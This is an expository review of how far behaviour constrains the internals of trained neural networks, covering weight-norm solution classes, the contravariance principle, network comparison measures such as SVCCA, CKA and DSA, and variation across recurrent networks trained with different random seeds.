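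### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden activity is ax, the output is abx, and the task is to double the input, so ab = 2. Three of the infinitely many solutions are

| a | b | Hidden activity when x = 3 | Output when x = 3 | Output noise when σ = 1 | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
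| √2 | √2 | 4.24 | 6 | 1.41 | 4 |

Without noise, these networks behave identically for every input. No behavioural model fitted to their outputs could distinguish them, so no fitted parameter could correlate with a.

Now add random noise ε with standard deviation σ to the hidden unit. The output becomes

b(ax + ε) = 2x + bε

The average output is still 2x, but its standard deviation is bσ. A researcher who knows σ and fits a noise parameter to the outputs can calculate b, and from it a, which equals 2/b. If the network answers "high" whenever its output is positive, the probability of that answer depends on ax/σ, and the slope of the network's psychometric curve is proportional to a/σ. With σ = 1 and x = 1, the three networks answer "high" on 84%, 98% and 92% of trials. Across a population with the same σ, the fitted slope would correlate almost perfectly with a. If σ also varied between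 networks, the correlation would weaken, because a shallow slope could come from a small a or a large σ.

If the noise instead enters at the input, with standard deviation σₓ, the output noise contains no information about a or b, because its standard deviation is abσₓ = 2σₓ in every network.

A constraint during training works differently. If a weight penalty makes the network minimise a² + b² among the solutions with ab = 2, then

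a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (a − b)² + 4

which is smallest when a = b. The two weights must have equal magnitude, so the solution is (√2, √2) or the same pair with both signs reversed. A researcher who knows that training reached this minimum can infer the size of the hidden activity without measuring it.

Behaviour is therefore informative about internals only where some perturbation or constraint ties them together. In a population study, hidden noise makes differences in *a* show up in behaviour, so a correlation can appear. But the weight penalty gives every network the same magnitude of *a*, so that magnitude cannot correlate with anything.

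Hidden noise gives less complete information when there are more units. If the noise is independent across hidden units, the variances and correlations of the output noise reveal W₂W₂ᵀ. When a network has as many outputs as hidden units and W₂ is invertible, this is enough to recover the geometry of the hidden layer. But most networks in this literature have one or two outputs and a hundred or more hidden units, so much of their hidden activity could change without affecting even the noise in their outputs.

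### Which solutions fix the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all pairs of weight matrices that minimise squared error on the training data for linear networks with one hidden layer, in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They distinguished four classes of solution according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, X holds the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

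| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | the same in every solution |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | the same in every solution |

Least-squares solutions have the smallest possible overall map from input to output, which removes any response to input directions absent from the training data. This constrains the product W₂W₁ but leaves the hidden layer almost as free as before. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom with a task in which a network learns the positions of 16 items in a hierarchy of categories. They found a solution whose hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

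In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the hidden patterns up to a rotation or reflection. Individual units can still look arbitrary, but within each class the distances and angles between patterns are the same in every solution, regardless of the training run. For minimum-weight-norm solutions, the matrix of similarities between patterns is XᵀVSVᵀX, where V contains the input directions that matter for the task and S contains the strength with which the required map amplifies each one.

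The two constraints usually select different geometries. In the hierarchy task, the similarities in minimum-representation-norm solutions follow the hierarchy, while those in minimum-weight-norm solutions also reflect input similarity. In the one-unit network, if the only training input is x = 2, the squared hidden activity is 4a², and minimising 4a² + b² selects (1, 2) instead of (√2, √2). So a researcher must know exactly which constraint applied to infer internals from it.

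Robustness to noise can act as such a constraint, but again only if the noise enters at the right place. Braun and colleagues show that independent noise with variance σₓ² on the inputs raises the expected error by

(σₓ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

The effect of input noise on the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions but does not determine the hidden layer. Performance on new data also depends only on this product. Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the hidden layer. An error in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, and an error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activity W₁X, so a robust network must keep both W₂ and W₁X small. With noise suitably scaled in each layer, the most robust networks are exactly the minimum-representation-norm solutions.

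These classes also affect common methods of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions of the same class and repeatedly used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Accuracy depended more on the two networks' classes than on whether they computed the same function. Correlations between similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably when one of the networks was a least-squares solution, and stayed constant when both belonged to minimum-norm classes. Without evidence that training favours small weights or small activity, a difference in geometry between two networks may be unrelated to their behaviour.

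The theorems apply to linear networks trained on squared error, with a single hidden layer that has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers. They also assume that the network has reached the minimum exactly. They describe which solutions exist but do not predict which one a training run will find. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, often favours solutions with small norms even without an explicit penalty, so trained networks may be less arbitrary than the full set of solutions suggests.

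### Duplicated and unused units in nonlinear networks

Most invertible changes of the hidden layer no longer preserve behaviour once each unit applies a nonlinear function, because mixing the activity before the function is not equivalent to mixing it afterwards. Other freedoms remain. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, using rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. They then changed the networks in four ways that preserved their function on the data:

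- multiplying the weights into the units by a positive number and dividing the weights out of them by the same number
- adding units with random input weights and no effect on the output
- duplicating units and halving the output weights of both copies
- changing input weights along directions that never occur in the data.

The first three made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, although duplication did less harm because errors in the copies partly cancelled out. Only the fourth made them more sensitive to input noise. Both results agree with the linear theory.

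Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that a broad class of such changes affects hidden activity in only three ways: by adding, duplicating or rescaling the activity of units. Their starting point is that the table of similarities is a sum over units,

HᵀH = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

where H holds the hidden activity for every input and vⱼ lists the activity of unit j across those inputs. If a network contains ten copies of a unit, each with a tenth of the original output weight, the unit's contribution to this table is ten times as large but its effect on behaviour is the same. With enough spare units, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which minimising a norm makes the geometry unique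 again, with each unit's activity weighted by its contribution to the network's function. Their results cover networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence.

Duplicating a unit also leaves behaviour unchanged in a recurrent network, provided that the original unit's weights to other units and to the output are divided among the copies. The number of choice-selective units could therefore change without affecting any choice or response time. Wierda and colleagues found that this number correlates with speed across trained networks, but the correlation depends on which networks training tends to produce. The number of copies does affect behaviour when each unit has independent noise, because ten copies with a tenth of the weight each reduce the unit's contribution to output noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

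### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Like noise or a penalty, the task itself may restrict the solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the smaller and less varied the set of networks that can perform it. They call task A harder than task B if every network that solves A can also solve B, which makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B.

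As an example, Cao and Yamins compare sorting photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Very different networks could distinguish the shapes, but few could recognise the objects despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and background. Networks that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other and a brain that performs it. For this reason, they advise neuroscientists to train their models on realistic tasks instead of the simplest version of a task.

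They acknowledge that the principle is a tautology, since adding requirements can never add solutions, and they offer it as a heuristic with exceptions. Their definition of difficulty also cannot rank many pairs of tasks. For example, a network that remembers three bits need not be able to generate a sine wave, and vice versa, so neither task counts as harder.

Fewer solutions are also not necessarily more similar to one another. Suppose the solutions to an easier task have values of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on some internal property, and only those with values of 0 and 10 also solve a harder task. The average difference between two solutions then rises from 4.4 to 10, even though there are fewer of them. Something similar may happen with weights, since Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike but their weights less alike.

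Adding a requirement narrows the possible values of an internal property only if meeting the requirement depends on that property. In the one-unit network, testing more values of x does not exclude any pair with ab = 2, but requiring the output noise to stay below 1.5 when σ = 1 excludes (1, 2) because it limits b. If a harder task constrains only the noiseless outputs, it still allows renumbering, duplication and any other change that preserves the whole function.

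Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems for networks with several layers. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the network must use to perform it. In the first theorem, they prove that if two networks' activity in each of two successive layers matches up to a linear map and a constant shift, the used units in the earlier layer also match one to one, apart from rescaling. If the task requires at least 60 of 100 units in that layer, at least 60 must have a counterpart in the other network.

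A second theorem removes the need to assume a match at every layer. If two minimal networks match at the last layer, they almost always match unit by unit in the earlier layers too. A minimal network has no redundant units, which rules out most of the freedom that Theiss and colleagues describe. The exceptions to the theorem occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, but Yamins and Nayebi note that training does not sample this space evenly, so it could in principle favour the exceptions. Their main theorems do not cover recurrent networks, though they expect the results to extend to them.

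A strong version of contravariance would be a problem for studying individual differences. Minimal networks trained on a hard enough task would have nearly identical internals, leaving little variation for a correlation across networks. Easier tasks and spare units leave more variation, although some of it will be unrelated to behaviour.

### The space of recurrent solutions

Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, derive a theory for nonlinear recurrent networks, the type used in most population studies. In their model, each of N units has an input current xᵢ and an activity φ(xᵢ), usually tanh(xᵢ):

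τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + (g/√N) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + external input

output = (1/γN) Σᵢ Vᵢ φ(xᵢ)

Here τ is a time constant, J holds the recurrent weights, V holds the readout weights, and g sets the strength of the recurrent connections. The most important quantity is γ, a hyperparameter that controls how much training changes the recurrent weights. If the units' activity is unrelated to the readout weights, the positive and negative terms in the output mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N, and dividing by γN makes the output very small. To produce an output of useful size, training must align the activity with the readout weights. A larger γ requires more alignment, and so larger changes to the recurrent weights. When γ is close to zero, the recurrent weights stay random and training effectively adjusts only the readout weights.

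The theory describes very large networks through one summary of their activity, the correlation between the population's states at two times:

C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(t) φᵢ(t′)

As N grows, this function approaches the one that minimises

S(C) = S_random(C) + (γ²/2) tr(C⁻¹C_y)

where C_y is the corresponding correlation function of the target output. The first term comes from the theory of random networks and favours disordered, high-dimensional activity. The second is large when the network's activity contains little of the pattern over time that the target requires. Increasing γ gives the task more influence over the result.

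In this large-network limit, networks with the same task, g and γ have the same C, whatever their seed. They also share any property that depends only on C, such as the number of dimensions their activity spans. The individual weights and the responses of particular units can still differ between training runs. Each unit behaves like an independent draw from a distribution of possible responses, and γ and the task determine the shape of that distribution.

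Networks with different values of γ can behave nearly the same during training but differently afterwards. Clark and colleagues trained networks of 2,500 units to produce a single period of a sine wave, then let them run for five times as long. All of them reproduced that period with low error. Afterwards, networks with small γ became chaotic, while those with γ above a critical value settled into a repeating cycle. The critical value was higher for networks with stronger recurrent connections, and the theory predicted it accurately. Running a network beyond the training period can therefore show whether its γ is above or below the critical value, but not its exact γ.

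In a more realistic application, they trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight muscles as a monkey made 27 different reaching movements. Networks across a wide range of γ did so accurately, so muscle output alone revealed little about how much training had reorganised them. Comparing the networks with recordings from the monkey's motor cortex was more informative. Networks with almost random recurrent weights matched the recordings poorly, and the match improved sharply as γ rose from zero. For most networks with g above 1, the match was best when γ was around 0.1, but how much it declined at larger values depended on the similarity measure. The results rely on simulations because the theory's equations are still too hard to solve for this task, and the recordings come from one monkey.

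The theory is exact only for infinitely large networks. It also assumes that training adds noise to the weights, penalises large weights, and continues until the distribution of networks reaches equilibrium. Researchers usually train smaller networks with other methods and stop when performance is good enough, so networks with the same settings could reach qualitatively different solutions. In addition, γ is only one dimension of variation, and some tasks may need more. One theory of context-dependent choice, for example, has three components.

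Clark and colleagues also criticise the common practice of creating diversity by training small networks with different seeds. In their theory, such diversity at the population level comes from the limited number of units and disappears as networks grow, so they consider it neither controllable nor interpretable. They speculate that it is also a poor model of differences between people, because human brains are large enough for such chance variation to average out.

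A correlation across small networks can still be real if that argument holds, but the argument suggests a test. If units were independent draws and each had a 20% chance of being choice-selective, the proportion of such units would have a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across networks of 150 units, and 0.33 points across networks of 15,000. Researchers who find that this proportion varies with response time could therefore repeat the experiment with larger networks. If the differences come from limited network size, both the proportion and response time should vary less across the larger networks. If they vary as much as before, training is probably reaching distinct solutions that the theory does not describe.

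## Which properties recur across recurrent networks trained on the same task

Theory does not determine how much trained recurrent networks differ in practice, so researchers have trained thousands of them to find out. The answer depends on which internal property they compare. Networks can share nearly the same arrangement of fixed points but differ greatly in their patterns of activity. Every comparison method deliberately ignores some differences, so interpreting the results requires knowing which ones.

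### Comparing two networks

Two common methods for comparing representational geometry require running both networks on the same inputs and recording every unit's activity at every time step. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first drops the directions in which each network's activity varies little, typically keeping enough directions to account for about 95% of the variance. It then finds the weighted sum of one network's remaining activity that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the other's, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations measures similarity, and one minus the average serves as a distance.

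Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses a single formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activity of the two networks, with one column per unit and each unit's mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the activity or changing its overall size does not affect CKA. SVCCA is also unaffected by stretching along particular directions. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and another has the same activity except that the second unit's responses are three times as large. SVCCA gives a similarity of 1, and CKA gives 0.78. Neither method measures the order of events, since shuffling the time steps in the same way for both networks leaves the result unchanged.

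A fixed-point graph describes the layout of a network's dynamics but not the shape of its activity. It has a node for each fixed point. To find the connections, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it moved to, which gave a table of transition probabilities. They ordered each network's fixed points based on its outputs and measured the distance between two networks as the distance between their tables.

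Such a graph omits how quickly a network recovers from a disturbance. For example, the one-unit network hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁) with w = 2 has stable points at ±0.96, and a unit that starts near 0 is equally likely to reach either one. With w = 1.2 the stable points are at ±0.66, but the graph is the same, so the distance between the two graphs is zero. Yet one step reduces a small displacement from a stable point to 17% of its size in the first network and only to 68% in the second, so the first recovers much faster.

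Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how activity changes from one step to the next. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the researcher keeps the directions that explain 99% of a network's variance, combines each state with several earlier ones, and fits a matrix A that predicts the next combined state from the current one. The added history helps a linear rule to describe nonlinear dynamics. The distance between networks x and y is

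d_DSA = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection. DSA therefore ignores how the activity is oriented. Its scale depends on settings such as the number of earlier states, so distances from different tasks are not comparable.

A small DSA distance need not mean a small difference in behaviour. When both matrices are symmetric, the distance depends only on their eigenvalues. Changing the eigenvalues from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.5) gives a distance of 0.09, and changing them to (0.9, 0.4) gives 0.10. But the first change increases the time a memory takes to halve from about 7 steps to 69, while the second affects only activity that mostly disappears within two steps.

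For weights, Huang and colleagues used a distance that allows for the arbitrary numbering of units:

d_W = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

Here W₁ and W₂ are the recurrent weights of the two networks and P is any matrix that reorders units. The search algorithm correctly returned a distance of zero when given a network and a renumbered copy of it. The measure leaves out the input and output weights. It also counts some differences that have no effect on behaviour, such as reversing the sign of a tanh unit together with all its connections.

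### Different geometry, similar fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the first three of these methods to their 2,880 networks per task (96 configurations with 30 seeds each). The first task was Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory task (the flip-flop task). In the second, the network had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. In the third, the network received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to report the running total of the cued signal.

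In maps of the SVCCA distances, which place similar networks close together, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. CKA led to the same conclusion. However, the clusters are a poor guide to what the networks compute. On the running-total task, trained networks with rectified linear units were more similar to untrained networks of the same type, which cannot do the task, than to trained tanh networks.

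The fixed points varied less. On the memory task, the networks had eight stable points with saddles between them, as Sussillo and Barak had found, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, each input frequency had one fixed point, and the activity circled it at close to the required frequency. A graph with only one fixed point per input can't vary much, so agreement on this task is weaker evidence of universality.

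The running-total task fits the claim least well. The networks stored the total along an approximate line attractor, a row of fixed points each holding a different value. The graphs of these rows clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. Linear analysis around the fixed points showed that plain recurrent networks stored the total using one eigenvalue of about 1, while the more complex architectures, which have gates controlling how much of the old state to keep, spread it over many eigenvalues close to 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard these as versions of the same strategy, but the number of eigenvalues near 1 is an internal property that varies.

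Their maps show whether differences between networks depend on architecture or activation function. Networks with the same architecture and different seeds can still differ without forming clusters, and a study of individual differences needs this variation.

### The networks left out

Comparing two fixed-point graphs in this way requires both to have the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded the networks that did not have the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the population, or at most 287 networks on a task with 2,880.

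More than 90% of the networks agreed on the number of nodes despite large differences in design, which is good evidence of universality. But the graphs were similar partly because the comparison included only the networks that agreed. Later summaries tend to omit this restriction. For example, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, cites the study as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

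Some of the discarded networks may have performed the task in the usual way. Three separate one-unit memories, one for each bit, would have 3³ = 27 fixed points, eight of them stable. Sussillo and Barak found 26 in their network, also with eight stable ones. If 27 is the usual number, the rule would exclude their network for one missing saddle. A numerical search can also miss a fixed point.

Other networks may have used a different mechanism, but the number of fixed points could still explain only a little of the variation in behaviour. Suppose 10% of networks have an unusual number and respond one standard deviation more slowly than the rest, which is a large difference. The correlation between having an unusual number and response time would be about 0.29, which accounts for 8% of the variance in response time. If half the networks were unusual, the same difference would account for 20%.

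### What makes networks more or less alike

Huang and colleagues measured how much trained networks differ and tested what affects those differences. They trained 3,400 plain tanh networks, with 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions. The tasks were the flip-flop task, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination (deciding which of two pulses separated by a delay is larger) and path integration (tracking one's position from speed and direction of movement). Training stopped at a fixed error for each task. The final errors of the 50 networks in a condition typically differed by 1% to 18% of their mean, and that mean was below 2% of the error before training. Differences in performance are therefore unlikely to explain much of the variation between networks.

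Dynamical degeneracy is defined as the average DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty networks. Measurement noise was estimated by splitting each network's activity into two sets of trials and computing the distance between them. The 95% intervals for this noise level were 0.006 to 0.016 on the flip-flop task and 0.048 to 0.102 on the sine-wave task. Over all tasks, distances between networks were about ten times the noise level. Changing only the seed therefore produces real differences in dynamics, even on tasks where the fixed-point graphs are nearly universal.

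The measure of behavioural variation was the standard deviation, across networks, of the error on trials twice as long as in training, or with twice the delay in delayed discrimination. The table shows how variation between networks changed as each of four factors was increased.

| Factor increased | Behaviour on longer trials | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | less varied | less varied | more varied |
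| Feature learning | more varied | less varied | more varied |
| Network size | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Regularization | less varied | less varied | less varied |

The effects were largely consistent in direction across the four tasks, but their sizes are harder to interpret because neither DSA nor the weight distance has a natural unit. For example, a fall of 0.1 in average DSA distance can't be converted into milliseconds or percentage points of accuracy.

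#### Task complexity and the contravariance principle

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder in three ways, each of which made the networks' dynamics more similar and their weights less similar. They added input and output channels, so that a network had to remember more bits or produce several sine waves at once. They lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination, the only task that needed a long memory. They also required networks on that task to report how much the pulses differed as well as which was larger, and these networks developed extra line attractors.

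Huang and colleagues present this as an empirical validation of the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Their manipulations fit the principle's definition of difficulty, since a network that can remember four bits can also remember three. The results for dynamics agree with the principle but those for weights do not, so the outcome of the test depends on what one measures.

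The test is also incomplete, because the principle concerns every network that could perform the task and the experiment samples only those that training reaches. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) found that wider image classifiers have more directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Yet training makes wider recurrent networks more alike. This suggests that the spread of trained networks is a poor measure of how many solutions exist, although it is the relevant quantity for correlating differences between trained networks.

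#### Feature learning, size and regularization

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity patterns instead of reusing the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues controlled it with the parameter γ, which plays the same role in the theory of Clark and colleagues. Networks with a large γ reorganised around the task and arrived at similar dynamics. Their weights also moved further from their different starting values, which probably explains why the final weights were further apart. Harder tasks increased feature learning even when γ stayed the same, so part of the effect of task complexity may come from increased feature learning.

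Wider networks often learn fewer new features, which on its own makes dynamics vary more between networks. To isolate the effect of width, Huang and colleagues held γ, which controls the strength of feature learning, constant as they added units, and the dynamics became more alike. Without this control, the dynamics of the widest networks on the flip-flop task became more varied. Changing network size with standard settings could therefore make dynamics either more alike or more varied.

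The findings on weights are less convincing for size and regularization than for the other two factors. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the weight distance by the number of recurrent weights, N². In the networks they used for this test, the initial weights have variance N, so the distance between two unrelated random matrices grows roughly as N^1.5. The distance divided by N² therefore falls by a factor of about 1.4 whenever the width doubles, even before training. Regularization has a similar problem because it shrinks weights. Halving every weight in two networks also halves the distance between them, though their patterns of connection are no more alike.

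Two further checks support the results on dynamics. Greater complexity had the same effect in gated networks trained to produce sine waves, and all four factors had the same effects on dynamics and weights in plain networks trained to predict a chaotic system. Variation in geometry, measured with SVCCA, did not follow the same pattern.

### Why spread of error is not a behavioural parameter

This study summarises behavioural variation across 50 networks in a single number, whereas a learning rate or psychometric slope can be fitted to each network separately. The single number therefore cannot be correlated with internal properties across those networks. Each network's error on longer trials could be correlated with them, but that error is measured directly rather than fitted, and it combines the effects of several causes.

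On the flip-flop task, where the correct output is +1 or −1, a network whose output fades to 0.9 of the correct value has a mean squared error of 0.01. So does a network whose output is perfect except for having the wrong sign on one step in 400. A behavioural model with one parameter for fading and another for wrong responses would distinguish the two networks.

Variation in behaviour and variation in dynamics did not always change together. Harder tasks reduced both, but stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their errors on longer trials more varied. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks with strong feature learning overfit the training trials, which is consistent with the rise in average error on longer trials in three of the four tasks. They leave open how behavioural and dynamical variation are related.

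How each level was measured probably contributes to the mismatch. Errors cannot be negative, so their standard deviation tends to increase with their mean. If every network's error doubled, the standard deviation would also double, even though the networks would still differ by the same proportion. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would show how much of the increase remains.

DSA also used activity from training trials, while the behavioural test used longer trials, over which small differences in dynamics can grow. A memory with an eigenvalue of 0.99 retains 82% of its strength after 20 steps and 67% after 40, compared with 98% and 96% for an eigenvalue of 0.999. The gap grows from 16 to 29 percentage points. Yet the difference in eigenvalues adds at most 0.009 to the DSA distance in the symmetric case, which is less than the noise level on the delayed discrimination task. DSA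 could therefore miss a difference in dynamics that has a visible effect on behaviour.

### Several mechanisms for one task

Networks trained on the same task can also differ in mechanism. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, reported that small networks solved the same timing and memory tasks with different dynamics. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical hyperparameters fell into a few classes.

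Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, identified what recurs and what varies within one population of networks. They trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms, named theta, alpha, beta and gamma in order of increasing frequency. They scored each network only on how much of its average activity fell in the right frequency band, so networks could produce the rhythms in different ways.

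The networks switched between rhythms through three mechanisms. In one, different units became active for the new rhythm. In another, average activity shifted and brought the network near a different unstable fixed point, which changed its frequency. In the third, units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average. The mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run, as did the extent to which alpha, beta and gamma shared units. Theta had its own separate population of units in all 20 runs, though this is still compatible with exceptions in up to about 14% of runs. The overlap between the alpha and gamma populations would be a reasonable candidate to compare with behaviour, but the existence of a separate theta population would not, because it did not vary across these runs.

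#### Memory without stable fixed points

Three studies show that networks can solve the three-bit memory task without the eight stable points, one for each combination they have to remember. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity was linearly predictable from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without fixed-point attractors, holding information in patterns of activity that kept changing, and some performed better than usual under conditions outside their training.

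Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain why ordinary training favours fixed points. They studied a linear network that receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay. They minimised total activity plus λ times the size of the weights. When λ is large, the best solution stores the pulse in a single pattern that barely decays. When λ is small, the best solutions keep activity low during the delay by passing the signal through many patterns and amplifying it just before the response. Standard training tends to find small weights, and therefore the persistent pattern. In tanh networks that had to remember one of two stimuli, small weights led to separate stable points for the two memories, and these disappeared when λ fell below a critical value.

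The two kinds of solution differ in their sensitivity to noise. Let x(t) be the network's activity at time t for a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) be the effect on the final output of a small disturbance to each unit at that time. In a linear network that performs the task exactly, the product q(t)·x(t) equals 1 throughout the delay. Low activity therefore requires high sensitivity. If E_x and E_q are the total squared sizes of x and q over time, then

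E_x E_q ≥ τ²

With a delay of 5, a network's sensitivity must be at least 2.5 if its activity cost is 10, and at least 12.5 if its activity cost is 2. Sensitivity determines how much of the network's internal noise reaches its output. The exact bound does not apply to the tanh networks, but their sensitivity still rose as activity fell.

This suggests that networks with lower activity during the delay should have noisier memories, and hence a shallower psychometric slope when their units are noisy. Qian and Pehlevan obtained the trade-off by varying λ and averaged the results for the tanh networks over five seeds. Whether it also explains differences between seeds at the same λ remains to be tested.

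#### Changing the mechanism while keeping the behaviour

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues started from networks that had learned the three-bit memory task and changed their internals while preserving their outputs. They computed which combinations of weight changes have almost no effect on the outputs, made a small change using one of these combinations, corrected any drift in the outputs, and repeated the procedure. They did this for five networks of 64 units, each with the usual eight stable fixed points.

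Random steps replaced the eight fixed points with a continuous surface that had eight regions, one for each combination of bits. Within a region, the network's state kept moving, but mostly in directions that did not affect the output, so the memory remained intact. The number of fixed points also changed when the researchers chose steps to maximise the CKA or DSA distance from the original network. All the networks compared performed the task with more than 99.9% accuracy.

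The randomly altered networks were about as far from the originals, in both CKA and DSA, as independently trained networks are from each other. Two networks can therefore be a typical distance apart on these measures even when one has lost every fixed point, so we cannot conclude from that distance alone that they share a mechanism.

Some of the changes did affect behaviour outside the training conditions. The network with the most altered geometry recovered less well from disturbances to its state, and the one with the most altered dynamics lost its memories during long periods without input. In a separate experiment, recurrent networks controlled simulated flies searching for the source of an odour. An altered network reached the source at least as reliably as the original, but it swept from side to side less often and stayed further from the centre of the odour plume. Accuracy or reward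 would not reveal such differences, which is a reason to measure several aspects of behaviour.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues conclude that similarity between independently trained networks may partly reflect biases of the training procedure. Their method matches outputs only approximately and only on a chosen set of inputs. It shows which networks exist near a trained one but doesn't measure how often training would find them. The earlier finding that over 90% of trained networks share the same number of fixed points still holds for standard training, though the task allows much more variety.

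### Choosing a property that varies

Standard training on a memory task gives nearly every network the same number of stable fixed points, so the eigenvalues at those points and the distance from each point to the nearest saddle are better properties to compare with fitted behavioural parameters. The eigenvalues could affect how fast a network recovers from a disturbance, and the distance could affect how large a disturbance makes it switch to the wrong memory. For tasks that require a running total, the number of eigenvalues near 1 varies with architecture and may also vary with the seed.

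DSA, SVCCA, CKA and the weight distance each describe a pair of networks, so relating them to behavioural parameters takes an extra step. One option is to place the networks on a map and use their coordinates as internal properties, though a coordinate may have no clear meaning. Another is to check whether pairs with similar dynamics also have similar behavioural parameters, in which case the significance test must shuffle whole networks instead of pairs.

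Researchers can also increase the variation between networks. Huang and colleagues recommend small networks or weak feature learning to study individual differences. Small networks seem safer because they varied more in both dynamics and behaviour, and finding a correlation requires variation in both. Weak feature learning made dynamics more varied but errors on longer trials less varied. Given Clark and colleagues' criticism of small networks, researchers should also repeat any result in larger ones.

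A pilot study of 20 or 30 networks with the intended settings can rule out unsuitable properties with little compute. If a property has low reliability across these networks, either it hardly varies or the measurement is too noisy to detect the variation, and running more trials will show which.

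## Networks that differ only in their random seed

When networks differ only in their random seed, no hyperparameter can be a common cause of their behaviour and internal properties. Few studies have compared behaviour with internal properties under these conditions, and the two most informative ones reached different results. Wierda and colleagues found moderate correlations between a network's speed and the types of unit it contains. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak had earlier found only weak correlations between neural and behavioural measures on a different task (*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*).

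### Two hundred networks judging flashes and clicks

The task of Wierda and colleagues simplifies an experiment in which rats judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both. After a 100 ms delay, the network receives a noisy, roughly constant input for one second through a visual channel, an auditory channel or both. The strength of the input represents a rate between 9 and 16 Hz. The network classifies the rate as "high" or "low" by raising one of two outputs.

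Each network has 120 excitatory units, whose outgoing weights are all positive, and 30 inhibitory units, whose outgoing weights are all negative. This constraint, known as Dale's law, makes the units more like real neurons. Only the excitatory units feed the outputs. Every unit has its own random noise.

Training adjusts the constant offsets and the weights between units, but leaves the input and output weights at their random starting values. Networks with different seeds therefore still differ in their input and output weights after training. Wierda and colleagues attribute the variation in behaviour to the starting weights, although each network was also trained on its own random sequence of trials. Training several networks from the same starting weights on different trials would separate the two sources of variation.

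The networks varied widely in psychometric slope (the measure of accuracy), bias and mean response time. On average, they were faster and more accurate when both senses carried the signal, as rats were in the original experiment.

To classify the units, Wierda and colleagues averaged each unit's firing rate over the last 40 ms of correct trials that involved only one sense. This gives four averages per unit: auditory-high, auditory-low, visual-high and visual-low. A unit is choice-selective if both of its "high" averages exceed both of its "low" averages, or the reverse. It is modality-selective if both of its auditory averages exceed both of its visual averages, or the reverse.

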